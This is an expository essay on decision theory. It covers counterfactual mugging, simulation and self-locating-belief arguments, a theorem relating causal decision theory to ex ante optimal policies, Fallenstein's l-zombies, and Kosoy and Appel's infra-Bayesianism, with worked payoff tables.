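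The argument also depends on how the predictor works. A predictor might prove a theorem about the agent's program without running anything that could have experiences. Its forecasts could be just as accurate, but they would give the agent no reason to think it was inside one.

Neal accepts a restriction of this kind in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor forecasts from statistical facts about groups of similar people, he thinks the agent should take both boxes, even when the forecasts are accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking only one. He argues that only simulation could make forecasts of human choices nearly perfect, and that even simulation might fail to do so. Quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person's physical state, and small errors in a simulation might change its decision. Programs on digital computers are easy to copy exactly, but Neal treats their case as a different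 problem. Anyone who thinks a simulation would have no experiences can infer from their own experiences that they are not a simulation.

### Whose money is it?

A simulated agent never receives the money, and it will probably cease to exist soon after it chooses. The calculations above assume that it cares about the real agent's winnings as much as the real agent does. Neal says that if it doesn't care at all, it should choose as though it were real, because if it is simulated, its choice makes no difference to anything it wants. CDT then recommends taking both boxes and, by the same reasoning, refusing to pay after tails.

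Suppose the real agent values its own dollars at 1 each, and a simulated agent values a dollar for the real agent at w. An agent that thinks it has a one-half chance of being simulated pays after seeing tails if w exceeds 0.01. The threshold was the same for the weight on heads winnings when the agent knew that it was real and that the coin had landed tails. The simulation argument therefore requires the agent to care just as much about someone else's winnings, though in this case that person exists.

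Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation to lack this concern, because it has nearly the same thoughts as the real agent and is never sure that it isn't the real agent. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about their own future self. But people can care about their future selves because those selves will continue their lives and remember them, and the real agent will not continue the simulation's life in that way.

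Neal noted in 2006 that an agent avoids the difficulty if it wants the money for a charity. Both copies then want the same hospital to receive the $10,000, so neither has to care about the other. For a purely selfish agent, the simulation argument gives no reason to pay.

### Sleeping Beauty and the imperfect predictor

How confident an agent should be that it is simulated is a question of self-locating belief, or belief about where or when one is, or which of several copies one is. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once. On tails they wake her twice, and make her forget the first waking before the second. If she knows all this, how confident should she be when she wakes that the coin landed heads?

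"Halfers" answer 1/2, because Beauty was certain to wake at least once and so has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Cooper and colleagues show that the same puzzle arises with a Newcomb predictor that is 75% accurate. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 0.5. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. The box is then full with probability 0.75 for one-boxers and 0.25 for two-boxers, which gives the familiar expected values of $750,000 and $251,000. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, once in the simulation and once in reality, just as Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails.

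| | Credence in being simulated | CDT's advantage for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | about $332,667 |

The thirder and the halfer both take one box. The thirder's figure, multiplied by the average of 1.5 choices, is $499,000, which is the difference between the two ex ante values. The halfer's figure has no such relation to that difference, and with a smaller prize the halfer chooses wrongly. If the opaque box can hold only $2,500, one-boxing has an ex ante value of $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625. The thirder compares $2,500/3 with $2,000/3 and takes one box, while the halfer compares $2,500/4 with $3,000/4 and takes both.

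Thirding also stops irrelevant copies from affecting the decision. Suppose that whenever the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads, a bystander runs N extra simulations of the agent hearing the request, and the predictor ignores them. These simulations lower a thirder's credence in being the real agent and its credence in being the predictor's simulation by the same proportion, so it still pays. A halfer's credence in being the real agent stays at one half, but it divides its credence of one half in heads among N + 1 simulations, so it refuses once N exceeds 99.

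In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that CDT can recommend every ex ante optimal policy if the agent uses thirding and the only other choosers are exact copies of the agent.

### Treating other kinds of dependence as copies

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this result extends to every problem in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy, that is, whether there are always reasonable self-locating beliefs under which CDT recommends the ex ante optimal policy.

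In the model, the agent chooses a policy, which is a set of probabilities for its possible acts. Other parts of the world, called dependants, also choose acts. A dependence function F gives each dependant's policy for every policy the agent might have. For example, if the agent cooperates with probability p, a dependant cooperates with probability F(p). An exact copy has F(p) = p. For the 75% predictor, if p is the agent's probability of one-boxing, the probability of a full box is F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. F does not specify whether the dependence is causal, logical or merely statistical.

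A CDT agent in this model considers one choice at a time and holds fixed what it expects to do at every other point. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere can't gain by departing from it once. CDT can recommend exactly the ratifiable policies.

In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice, and a drug makes her forget the first choice before the second. Her choices count as cooperation only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

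| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

The twins think alike, but Theodora is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can think of this as a vote. Each time Theodora chooses, she runs three simulations of Dorothea, then copies the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. At least two simulations cooperate with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which is F(p).

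There are now seven copies of Dorothea: three simulations for each of Theodora's two choices, and Dorothea herself. Thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 in being simulated. A simulated vote matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In that case it changes Theodora's chance of cooperating by 2/3, and this helps Dorothea only if Theodora cooperates on the other occasion too. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore

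(6/7) × 3 × F(p) × (4/3)p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2

This is zero when p is about 0.36 or 0.88. The values of these policies, and of always cooperating or always defecting, are:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value | Can CDT recommend it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is on CDT's list, but so is the worst policy Dorothea could have chosen, which is to cooperate with probability 0.36.

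### What the theorem guarantees

Votes among a finite number of simulations can produce only certain polynomials, so many dependence functions can't come from them. In a second version of the twins' problem, for example, F contains a square root. Cooper and colleagues devised a method that only needs F to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the agent's policy changes a dependant's policy at a definite rate. The more strongly a dependant responds to small changes, the more credence the agent gives to being that dependant. In the square-root version, Dorothea can have a credence of 5/6 in being Theodora at one of her two choices, and she then rightly cooperates.

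Their main theorem says that if F is differentiable, CDT combined with these beliefs can recommend a policy π if and only if

∂V(π)/∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a

Here V(π) is the ex ante value of the policy, and the derivative is the rate at which that value changes as the policy moves towards always doing a. An ex ante optimal policy must satisfy this condition, because otherwise a small change would improve it. But any policy that no small change improves to first order also satisfies it, even if a very different policy would be much better.

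Neal considers a Newcomb predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. Suppose the agent expects every copy to take both boxes. If it is a simulation, the other two will outvote it, and if it is real, one-boxing costs it $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, although it earns only $1,000.

The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. If every copy does this independently, the real agent expects about eight cents more than $1,000,000. It occasionally takes the extra $1,000, while the simulations hardly ever produce a majority for two-boxing. Neal argues that because the best policy can lead copies to choose differently, an agent shouldn't assume that it and its simulations will always do the same thing.

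The theorem shows that CDT permits the best policy, but not that a CDT agent will adopt it, because the agent still has to choose among ratifiable policies. If it picks the one with the highest ex ante value, it is using the updateless agent's standard, and the self-locating beliefs show only that CDT permits this choice.

### Poisoned wine

The method fails when a dependant's policy changes discontinuously. In Cooper and colleagues' example, a predictor poisons some wine if it forecasts any nonzero chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. If the agent drinks with probability p, its policy is worth −100p for every p above zero, so the best policy is never to drink.

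But that policy is not ratifiable. Suppose the agent expects never to drink. If it is real, the wine is good, and it would gain 1 by drinking now. If it is inside the prediction, drinking would cause the predictor to poison the wine, but this makes no difference because it expects the real agent not to drink. Any nonzero credence in being real is therefore enough to make it drink.

The harm occurs only if the predictor forecasts drinking and the agent also drinks. CDT considers changing one of these at a time. If the predictor instead poisoned the wine with probability p, equal to the agent's chance of drinking, the agent would be poisoned with probability p², which is negligible for very small p. The policy's value would be p(1 − p) − 100p², and the best policy would be to drink once in 202 times. With the jump in the probability of poisoning, even the slightest chance of drinking means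 that the agent always finds poisoned wine, and considering one change at a time misses this.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs solve the problem. They assume only that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that exists, expects its choice to influence what that copy does, and gives no credence to situations that can't arise under its policy.

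The copies must also be able to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to open one of two boxes, and a predictor puts $3 in the box that its simulation of the agent does not open. If the simulation opens neither, the predictor fills one at random. If the agent and its simulation toss separate coins to choose a box, the agent gains an average of 50 cents. If they share random numbers, they always choose the same box and the agent finds it empty, so they should open neither. But an agent that expects to open neither also expects each box to have an even chance of holding $3, so it pays $1 to open one.

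Even where the method works, it requires strange beliefs. These beliefs are not unique, because adding a simulation that the predictor ignores changes the agent's credences but not the recommended policies. Cooper and colleagues also allow an agent to think it might be something with different observations. A twin in red shoes may have to give some credence to being the twin in blue shoes, though it would make no obvious mistake if it looked at its shoes and concluded that it was not its twin. They suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, even a forecast that simulates nobody. That is a possible view of what "I" refers to, but its main attraction here is that it makes CDT agree with the best policy.

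### If the coin also landed heads

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with several possible results produces all of them, each in its own branch of reality. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin toss with a measurement whose two results have equal weight. One version of the agent is asked for $100, and another receives $10,000 if the predictor forecasts that the first would pay. The heads situation is then actual but distant, like the twin's room in the prisoner's dilemma.

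If the other branch is real, the sums stay the same. Paying costs $100 in this branch and raises the average over both branches by $4,950. An agent that cares only about its own branch still refuses. An agent that would give the money to a hospital has a stronger reason to pay, because the other branch now has real patients. Someone who refuses can still object that the $10,000 would go to somebody else, but no longer that it doesn't exist.

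This reason does not apply to every coin. How an ordinary coin lands may depend on conditions settled long before the toss, so that it lands tails in almost every branch that contains this agent. An agent that pays only because of many worlds would then pay after a quantum measurement but refuse after an ordinary toss, even if the predictor, odds and sums were the same. That may be right, but few people who would pay the predictor seem to have this distinction in mind.

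Modal realism, the view for which Lewis is best known, holds that all possible worlds exist and are as real as this one. For any coin, then, there is certainly a world where it landed heads. But whatever the agent does, there are also worlds where people much like the agent pay and worlds where they refuse. Lewis held that nothing in one world causes anything in another. The agent's decision benefits somebody in a heads world only if it is linked to what the predictor there forecasts. Modal realism implies that the beneficiary is real but doesn't establish that link, so someone who doubts acausal influence can doubt it here too.

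### Agents that exist only as programs

In *SUDT* (short for Simple Updateless Decision Theory, a simplified model of updateless choice), Benja Fallenstein argues that the other version of the agent need not be real in any of these senses. In this version of counterfactual mugging, a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads has landed heads, and the predictor asks the agent to choose H, which saves the world, or T, which destroys it. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have saved the world only if it had predicted that the agent would choose T on heads. A policy of choosing H therefore saves the world with probability 0.001, and one of choosing T saves it with probability 0.999.

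Suppose the coin lands tails. Nobody experiences hearing the request, but the predictor works out what the agent would have chosen, and the fate of the world depends on the answer. The version of the agent that hears the request exists only as a program, which still produces a definite answer. Fallenstein calls such a version an l-zombie and argues that its choice should count because it affects the real world. The program's answer is the same whether or not anyone has the experience, so an agent that chooses H because it sees that the coin landed heads is following the reasoning that would destroy the world on tails.

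Unlike the simulation argument, this one applies even if the predictor only proves theorems. The agent may reply that it is having an experience, so it knows it is not an l-zombie. That seems correct, but it doesn't fully answer Fallenstein, who can say that the agent and the l-zombie are the same program and so make the same choice. FDT relies on this same logical dependence, and talk of zombies makes it more vivid without giving a new reason to accept it. Fallenstein thinks the argument is even clearer if every mathematically possible experience exists, because then there are no l-zombies and the other version of the agent has experiences too.

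The argument also applies when the agent's evidence leaves some doubt. A predictor puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same biased coin. On heads, it asks all of them to choose, and the world survives if they all say H. On tails, it asks one person at random, and the world survives if that person says T. Anyone who hears the question should be about 1,000 to 1 confident of heads, because on tails the predictor would almost certainly have asked someone else. Yet if everyone would say T, the world survives with probability 0.999. On tails, 999,999 people never hear the question, but the person who does reasons as they would have. Because this link is to an actual person, a sceptic about l-zombies has less to object to.

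A commenter on *SUDT* objected that an agent might care only about worlds in which it exists and makes the choice. Such an agent chooses H, and the formal theory allows its preferences. Fallenstein agrees that a decision theory shouldn't tell agents what to value, but gives two reasons to doubt that updating is just indifference to other worlds. One is that Fallenstein would still care about the real world after learning that they were an l-zombie who could affect it.

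The other, more general reason is that an indifferent agent has to give some constant utility, c, to every outcome in which it never faces the choice. In the original counterfactual mugging, paying is then worth 0.5c − 50 and refusing 0.5c, so the agent refuses whatever c is. In the hitchhiker problem with a perfect driver, a policy of paying gets the agent to town and is worth 999,000. Under a policy of refusing, the agent never faces the choice in town, so that policy is worth c. The indifferent agent pays only if c is below 999,000, whereas an agent that updates on being in town refuses without needing a value for c. So indifference to other worlds matches updating when a policy changes only the utility of situations, but not when it changes whether the agent faces the choice. This counts against treating the two as equivalent, though an agent could still adopt the indifference as a preference.

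### Paying because it is right

In all these proposals, the supposed beneficiary of the agent's payment is someone elsewhere. But we can also describe an updateless agent as caring only about whether its own act in the actual world is right. On this reading, the right act is the one with the highest ex ante value, so the agent pays. After seeing tails, it no longer believes that heads has a probability of one half, but that number remains part of its fixed standard of right action, much as a person might keep a promise without expecting any good to come of it.

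Such an agent is satisfied because it did the right thing. It takes no comfort in the thought of a richer self on heads, because it believes the heads situation is impossible given what it has learned. If it values only doing right, it loses $100 by paying but no utility, and nobody can exploit it by asking for the money.

A designer who will receive the agent's winnings and must write its program before the toss does best by giving it this standard. The reading also does not assume that simulations, branches or l-zombies exist, and an agent can follow it while believing that the $10,000 does not exist.

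This reading describes the agent's motive but doesn't show that anyone should share it. We could equally say that an agent that refuses to pay is doing what is right by a function that gives heads no weight after tails. The designer's reason applies to someone who doesn't yet know how the coin will land, and a person who wasn't built to follow the function can ask why they should adopt it now. But the reading does explain how someone who already accepts the standard could pay without thinking that anyone, anywhere, will be better off.

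## Which kinds of dependence on unobserved behaviour can be stated without reference to the whole policy?

An updateless agent compares complete policies, including what they prescribe after observations it may never make. Most mathematical models of learning leave no room for this. In these models an agent acts, its environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. The environment can respond to what the agent has done, but not to what it would have done. Some problems with predictors still fit into this form, and others do not. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, gives a formal test for telling them apart. (Appel writes under the name Diffractor.)

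### Beliefs that leave the forecast open

An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to everything that might happen. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy argued that an agent smaller than the world it lives in can't be expected to do this. The difficulty is especially severe when that world contains a predictor, because if the agent and the predictor could predict each other, either could try to do the opposite of what the other expected.

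Kosoy and Appel represent a belief as a set of probability distributions. For example, an agent might know that every even-numbered bit in an endless sequence is 0 and have no idea about the odd-numbered bits. A single distribution must assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too, but the set of all distributions under which the even-numbered bits are 0 doesn't constrain them.

The agent then judges each policy by its worst case. If E is the set, the value of a policy π is

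V(π) = min over e in E of the expected utility of π in e

and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value. Researchers in this field call the imaginary adversary who picks the worst member of the set "Murphy". An agent with several hypotheses has one such set for each. It gives each set a prior probability and averages the worst cases.

### What an update has to remember

Worst-case reasoning makes updating harder, even when nobody predicts anything. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, show this with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two reward schemes is in force:

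- Under Copy, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- Under Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says. On heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Policy | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

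The best policy is always to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent simply conditions each scheme on heads, either answer could yield 1 or 0. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, although it preferred "tails" before the coin landed.

The agent can fix this by counting what each scheme would have paid on tails. If it says "tails" on tails, that branch contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under Reverse Heads. With these amounts included, saying "heads" now is worth 1 under Copy and 0.25 under Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 under Copy and 0.75 under Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as it had planned.

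After an observation, each member of the set therefore becomes a pair (m, b). The measure m covers the histories that are still possible, where a history is a full sequence of observations and acts. It keeps their original probabilities, so its total may be less than 1. The constant b is the expected utility secured in the branches that the agent did not observe, already multiplied by their probabilities. An act's value in that member is

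b + Σ m(h) U(h)

where the sum runs over the remaining histories h that are consistent with the act. (The full rule also rescales all the values, which doesn't affect their order.)

With a single probability distribution, the constant b would add the same amount to every act and could be dropped. Here b matters because it differs between members of the set, and the agent's act can change which member is the worst. The update rule also depends on what the agent would have done in the other branches, because b does. After the update, the agent needs only a number that summarises how the rest of its policy would have fared, not the whole policy.

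### The $10,000 after tails

In counterfactual mugging, the set has one member for each forecast the predictor might have made. The agent assumes that if it ever acts against the forecast, it enters an imaginary state of infinite reward, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana. The agent plans for the worst case, and a member that might lead to Nirvana can't be the worst case. So the agent ends up considering only the members where the forecast is right, without having to assume that the forecast will match its act. Experience never contradicts the Nirvana assumption, because a perfect predictor's forecasts never fail.

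After the coin lands tails, the measure gives weight 0.5 to the tails branch in both members. The value of b is 5,000 if the forecast was "pay", because the predictor would have paid $10,000 on heads, and 0 if the forecast was "refuse".

| | Forecast "pay" | Forecast "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 | Infinite | 4,950 |
| Refuse | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays. Without the constant, the worst cases would be −50 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent would refuse. In a summary of the theory, adamShimi writes that its updates "don't throw away useful information".

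People who refuse to pay after tails dispute whether the information is useful. They can agree that b is 5,000 if the forecast was "pay", but object to adding it to the value of an act performed after tails. Diffractor and Vanessa require from the outset that the earlier and later selves agree, and they introduce b to meet that requirement. The constant shows that an agent can update and still follow its original policy, which is an advance on simply telling it not to update, but it doesn't provide a reason to want the two selves to agree.

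### Ruling out a history by acting against it

The theory sorts problems by how the distribution over histories may depend on the policy.

- In a **causal** problem, the distribution comes from a set of ordinary environments, each of which responds only to the acts and observations so far.
- In a **pseudocausal** problem, the rules fix a list of possible distributions, and a policy excludes those in which the agent does something the policy forbids. Any distribution that is possible under one policy is also possible under another that acts the same way in every history to which the distribution gives positive probability.
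- In an **acausal** problem, the distribution may depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do after observations that have probability zero.

The last class includes the others, but below, "acausal" describes only problems that are not pseudocausal. This is narrower than "acausal influence", which pseudocausal problems also involve.

Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal. Its rules allow two distributions over histories. In one, the agent receives $10,000 on heads and pays on tails. In the other, it receives nothing on heads and refuses to pay on tails. An agent that would pay can't be in the second distribution, because the agent refuses in half of it. Paying therefore benefits the agent by making the worse distribution inconsistent with its action. This description needs only the two distributions and the agent's own act, not a policy that the predictor reads.

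XOR blackmail fits the same pattern, since a mistaken forecast of either sort would run a risk of being contradicted. With a 1% chance of termites, the two members of the set after the letter arrives are:

- forecast "pay": the letter has weight 0.99, and b is −10,000 because of the 1% chance of termites without a letter;
- forecast "refuse": the letter has weight 0.01, and b is 0.

Paying is worth −10,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10,990 in the first, and refusing is worth −0.01 × 1,000,000 = −10,000 in the second. The other two combinations lead to Nirvana. So the agent refuses to pay, even though it has updated on the letter.

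Pseudocausal problems are the ones whose dependence on unobserved behaviour can be stated without referring to the whole policy. Adding Nirvana as a possible observation turns any pseudocausal problem into a causal one, in which the environments need to respond only to the agent's acts. They send the agent to Nirvana when it contradicts the forecast.

Even in an acausal problem, the theory limits how far ahead a predictor may look, because without a restriction of this kind there might be no best policy. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, it allows a predictor that fills today's box if it expects the agent to one-box for the next hundred rounds. It excludes one that requires the agent to one-box forever, because changing the plan for an arbitrarily distant round would then change what is in today's box.

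### The million that never appears

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is acausal, because the forecast concerns what the agent would do on seeing the million, which it may never see. A policy must say what to do whether the million is there or missing, so there are four:

| Policy if the million is there / if it is missing | Forecast "leave": million there | Forecast "take": million missing | Worst case | Actual result |
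|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave / take | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave / leave | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take / take | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take / leave | Infinite | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The problem is in the first row. An agent that would leave the $1,000 if it saw the million must account for a predictor that wrongly expects it to take the $1,000. That predictor leaves the million out, so the agent sees one empty box and takes the $1,000 in the other. Nirvana does not remove this case, because the agent never sees the million and so never contradicts the forecast.

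The policies "leave / take" and "take / take" therefore tie at $1,000, although the first actually earns a million and the second a thousand. The theory permits the better policy but gives no reason to prefer it. Updating doesn't break the tie. If an agent sees the million and would have taken the $1,000 had the million been missing, the forecast "take" has weight zero on what the agent sees and a constant b of 1,000. Leaving and taking then both have a worst case of $1,000, so the agent is indifferent even though it can see the million.

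Transparency alone does not cause this problem. Suppose the predictor instead fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the box *empty*. An agent with that policy is safe from a mistaken forecast, because the predictor would have to show it the empty box, and the agent would then leave the $1,000 and prove the forecast wrong. So the agent can count on seeing the million, and since the forecast doesn't depend on what it does when the box is full, it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. This agent is willing to lose $1,000 if the box is empty because that policy ensures the box will be full. In ordinary transparent Newcomb, the agent has to give up the $1,000 when the box is full to make a full box possible, and a false forecast can still leave it facing an empty one.

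### What a little noise changes

Now suppose the predictor has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what its forecast calls for, whether that means filling the box or leaving it empty. If it wrongly expects the agent to take the $1,000, there is a 1% chance that the agent sees the million, leaves the $1,000 and reaches Nirvana. A 1% chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so this case can no longer be the worst.

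| Policy if the million is there / if it is missing | Forecast "leave" | Forecast "take" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave / take | $990,010 | Infinite | $990,010 |
| Leave / leave | $990,000 | Infinite | $990,000 |
| Take / take | Infinite | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Take / leave | Infinite | $10,010 | $10,010 |

The agent leaves the $1,000, and would do the same if the predictor erred once in a trillion trillion cases. As the error rate falls towards zero, the worst case of the best policy rises towards $1,000,000, but at exactly zero it drops to $1,000.

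This jump depends on making Nirvana infinitely good. Diffractor and Vanessa also describe a version in which Nirvana pays the highest ordinary reward at every later step, which fits the theory of learning better but handles fewer problems. Suppose Nirvana is worth N dollars. With a 1% error rate, "leave / take" is worth 0.01N + 990 under the forecast "take", so N must be about $99 million before the agent can ignore that forecast. If N is $2 million, the agent still leaves the $1,000, but only because $20,990 is more than $11,000. False forecasts and Nirvana never occur, but they now determine the value the agent assigns to its best policy. In a problem with slightly different payoffs, they could make it choose wrongly.

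The noise can also come from the agent. Kosoy described an agent that occasionally does the opposite of what it intends. The predictor forecasts the agent's intention, then fills the box according to what the agent will do after a biased coin keeps or reverses that intention. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that the agent intends to take both boxes, it must still fill the box in the rare cases where the coin reverses the intention. The agent then sees the million and intends to leave the $1,000, which contradicts the forecast, even though the coin makes it take both boxes.

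Learning agents need to try unplanned acts occasionally anyway, so this may be only a small drawback for them. Kosoy still called the fix "a little hacky" and saw no deep justification for it. Another fix assigns an infinitesimal probability to observations that would otherwise have probability zero. It gives the right answer without random acts, but complicates the mathematics considerably.

### Exposure and control

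The division between pseudocausal and acausal problems does not always match the division between control of utility and control of probability. The two divisions match in counterfactual mugging, which is pseudocausal and where the policy does not affect the probability of the request, and in transparent Newcomb, which is acausal and where the policy determines whether the million appears. But XOR blackmail is pseudocausal even though a policy of paying makes the letter far more likely.

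For each forecast, the table relates the two divisions by giving a pair (m, b), where m is the total weight on what the agent has observed and b is the utility secured elsewhere. Death in the desert has utility 0. In transparent Newcomb, the agent would take the $1,000 if the million were missing.

| Observation | Forecast: pay, or leave the $1,000 | Forecast: refuse, or take the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
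| Counterfactual mugging: the request | weight 0.5, b = 5,000 | weight 0.5, b = 0 |
| XOR blackmail: the letter | weight 0.99, b = −10,000 | weight 0.01, b = 0 |
| Hitchhiker, 99% driver: being in town | weight 0.99, b = 0 | weight 0.01, b = 0 |
| Transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor: the million | weight 1, b = 0 | weight 0, b = 1,000 |
| Mugging where the predictor asks only payers: the request | weight 0.5, b = 5,000 | weight 0, b = 0 |

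If the weights in a row differ, the policy controls the probability of the observation. The constants represent what happens where the agent doesn't make that observation. Changing the zero point of utility changes the constants but not the weights. For example, counting survival as 0 and death as −1,000,000 would give the hitchhiker's rows large negative constants.

Whether a problem is pseudocausal depends on which weights are zero, because an agent can contradict a forecast only if it has some chance of making the observation that the forecast concerns. Control of probability comes in degrees, but the distinction between pseudocausal and acausal problems depends only on whether the chance of making that observation is zero or positive.

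In the last row, for example, the predictor asks only those it expects to pay. An agent that would pay then has to consider a predictor that wrongly expects it to refuse, and so gives it nothing on heads and never asks it on tails. This lowers the worst case of paying to $0, the same as for refusing. Not asking refusers changes nobody's winnings, but it moves the problem from one class to the other.

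A zero does no harm if it belongs to the forecast the agent wants. A perfect bully attacks only people he expects to give in, so he never tests a forecast that his victim would fight. If he wrongly expects his victim to give in, he attacks and the victim fights. The worst case is then $0 for fighting and −$100 for giving in, so the agent adopts a policy of fighting. This theory therefore handles threats against an accurate attacker more easily than promises to an accurate rescuer, though in both cases the agent's policy completely controls whether it faces the choice.

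### Is the perfect predictor a fair test?

No decision theory can be expected to succeed at everything, since someone could always invent a predictor that fines whoever follows it. Yudkowsky proposed that a problem is fair if its outcome depends on what the agent does and not on the reasoning behind it. Kosoy suggested a stricter condition, under which the environment may respond to what the agent would do later or in another branch, but may not punish the agent for what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. She said such a situation is "not even a real counterfactual, in some sense". When Filan asked about the cases this condition leaves out, she answered that it may be good enough, but she wasn't sure.

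There is a good argument for Kosoy's condition if the agent has to learn how its world works. She imagines an agent that plays the same game many times and builds a model from what it sees. An agent that has only ever seen the million missing has no experience of what would happen if it were willing to leave the $1,000. But in counterfactual mugging, an agent that sometimes pays and sometimes refuses is asked to pay about half the time, and can compare what it receives on heads under each policy.

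The condition seems too strict as a general standard of fairness, though. It excludes the hitchhiker problem if the driver is never wrong but allows it if she errs once in a trillion trillion trips, a difference no passenger could detect. Anyone who thinks it sensible to be trustworthy with the fallible driver is unlikely to think the problem becomes unfair when she stops making errors. This matters little in practice, since nobody meets a perfect predictor, but the case shows that the theory's agent can reach the right answer for a fragile reason.

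The full theory doesn't fail on these problems either. An agent that starts from the acausal description, with a distribution for each complete policy, leaves the $1,000 even when the predictor is perfect. It fails only when it has to recover the dependence on its policy from environments that respond to acts. Kosoy also limited her answer to the "straightforward version" of infra-Bayesianism, so it may not hold for every form of the theory. In a second interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), she presented a later development that treats the agent as part of the physical world, not as something outside it that exchanges acts and observations.

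### Objections to planning for the worst

Nirvana can seem to write the desired answer into the problem. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent that gives no credence to false forecasts makes the same comparison as the infra-Bayesian agent, without needing infinite rewards. The two agents differ in counterfactual mugging, where after tails the EDT agent discards the heads branch and the infra-Bayesian agent keeps it in b. But an updateless agent with ordinary probabilities would also pay, so these examples alone don't show that sets of distributions are necessary.

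Kosoy has a partial answer to the charge that Nirvana is arbitrary. If an event is impossible, the set of distributions describing what follows it is empty, and by the usual mathematical convention the minimum over an empty set is infinite. Worst-case reasoning therefore assigns infinite reward to an impossible event. In a later note on the introduction, a co-author wrote that the trick began as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now follows from the mathematics.

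Another limitation is that, with infinite reward, the device works only for agents that never choose at random. An agent that tossed a coin to decide would sometimes contradict any definite forecast, so its expected reward would be infinite whatever the forecast was. Diffractor and Vanessa treat a random choice as a definite decision to consult a random-number generator in the environment, and that generator may be biased or open to inspection. They see this as more realistic, since an agent can't take a private source of randomness for granted.

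Outside these tidy problems, the main worry is the agent's pessimism. If the set contained every conceivable environment, the agent would prepare for disasters that nobody has reason to expect, and the theory has no rule for which environments to leave out. Dividing the environments into separate hypotheses with prior probabilities reduces this problem. A hypothesis in which a meteor destroys everything whatever the agent does lowers the value of all policies equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. A hypothesis in which some precaution would help still affects the choice, in proportion to its probability and to how much the precaution would achieve. An ordinary Bayesian would treat the meteor in much the same way, but within each hypothesis this agent still assumes that everything left open will go as badly as it can.

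The link with learning is also weak for problems an agent meets only once. According to Kosoy, an agent that repeatedly plays a pseudocausal problem will eventually earn as much as the best updateless policy, provided its prior includes a suitable hypothesis. In repeated counterfactual mugging, a player who pays on tails collects $10,000 on later tosses that land heads. But Nesov stipulated that the offer never comes again, so an agent facing his version has no such record to learn from. It must already have the right hypothesis and the 0.5 that fixes how much the unobserved branch adds to b. Later work on infra-Bayesian learning includes the 2025 paper *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* and an introduction, from the same year, to what infra-Bayesian agents can learn. Diffractor and Vanessa now call the 2020 notation obsolete and recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

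## Whose probabilities should weigh the counterfactual branches?

Paying was worth $4,950 before the toss because the agent multiplied the $10,000 by a probability of one half. If heads has weight p instead, paying is worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above 1/101. Once the agent has seen tails, its own probability for heads is zero, so any case for paying has to take p from some other state of knowledge.

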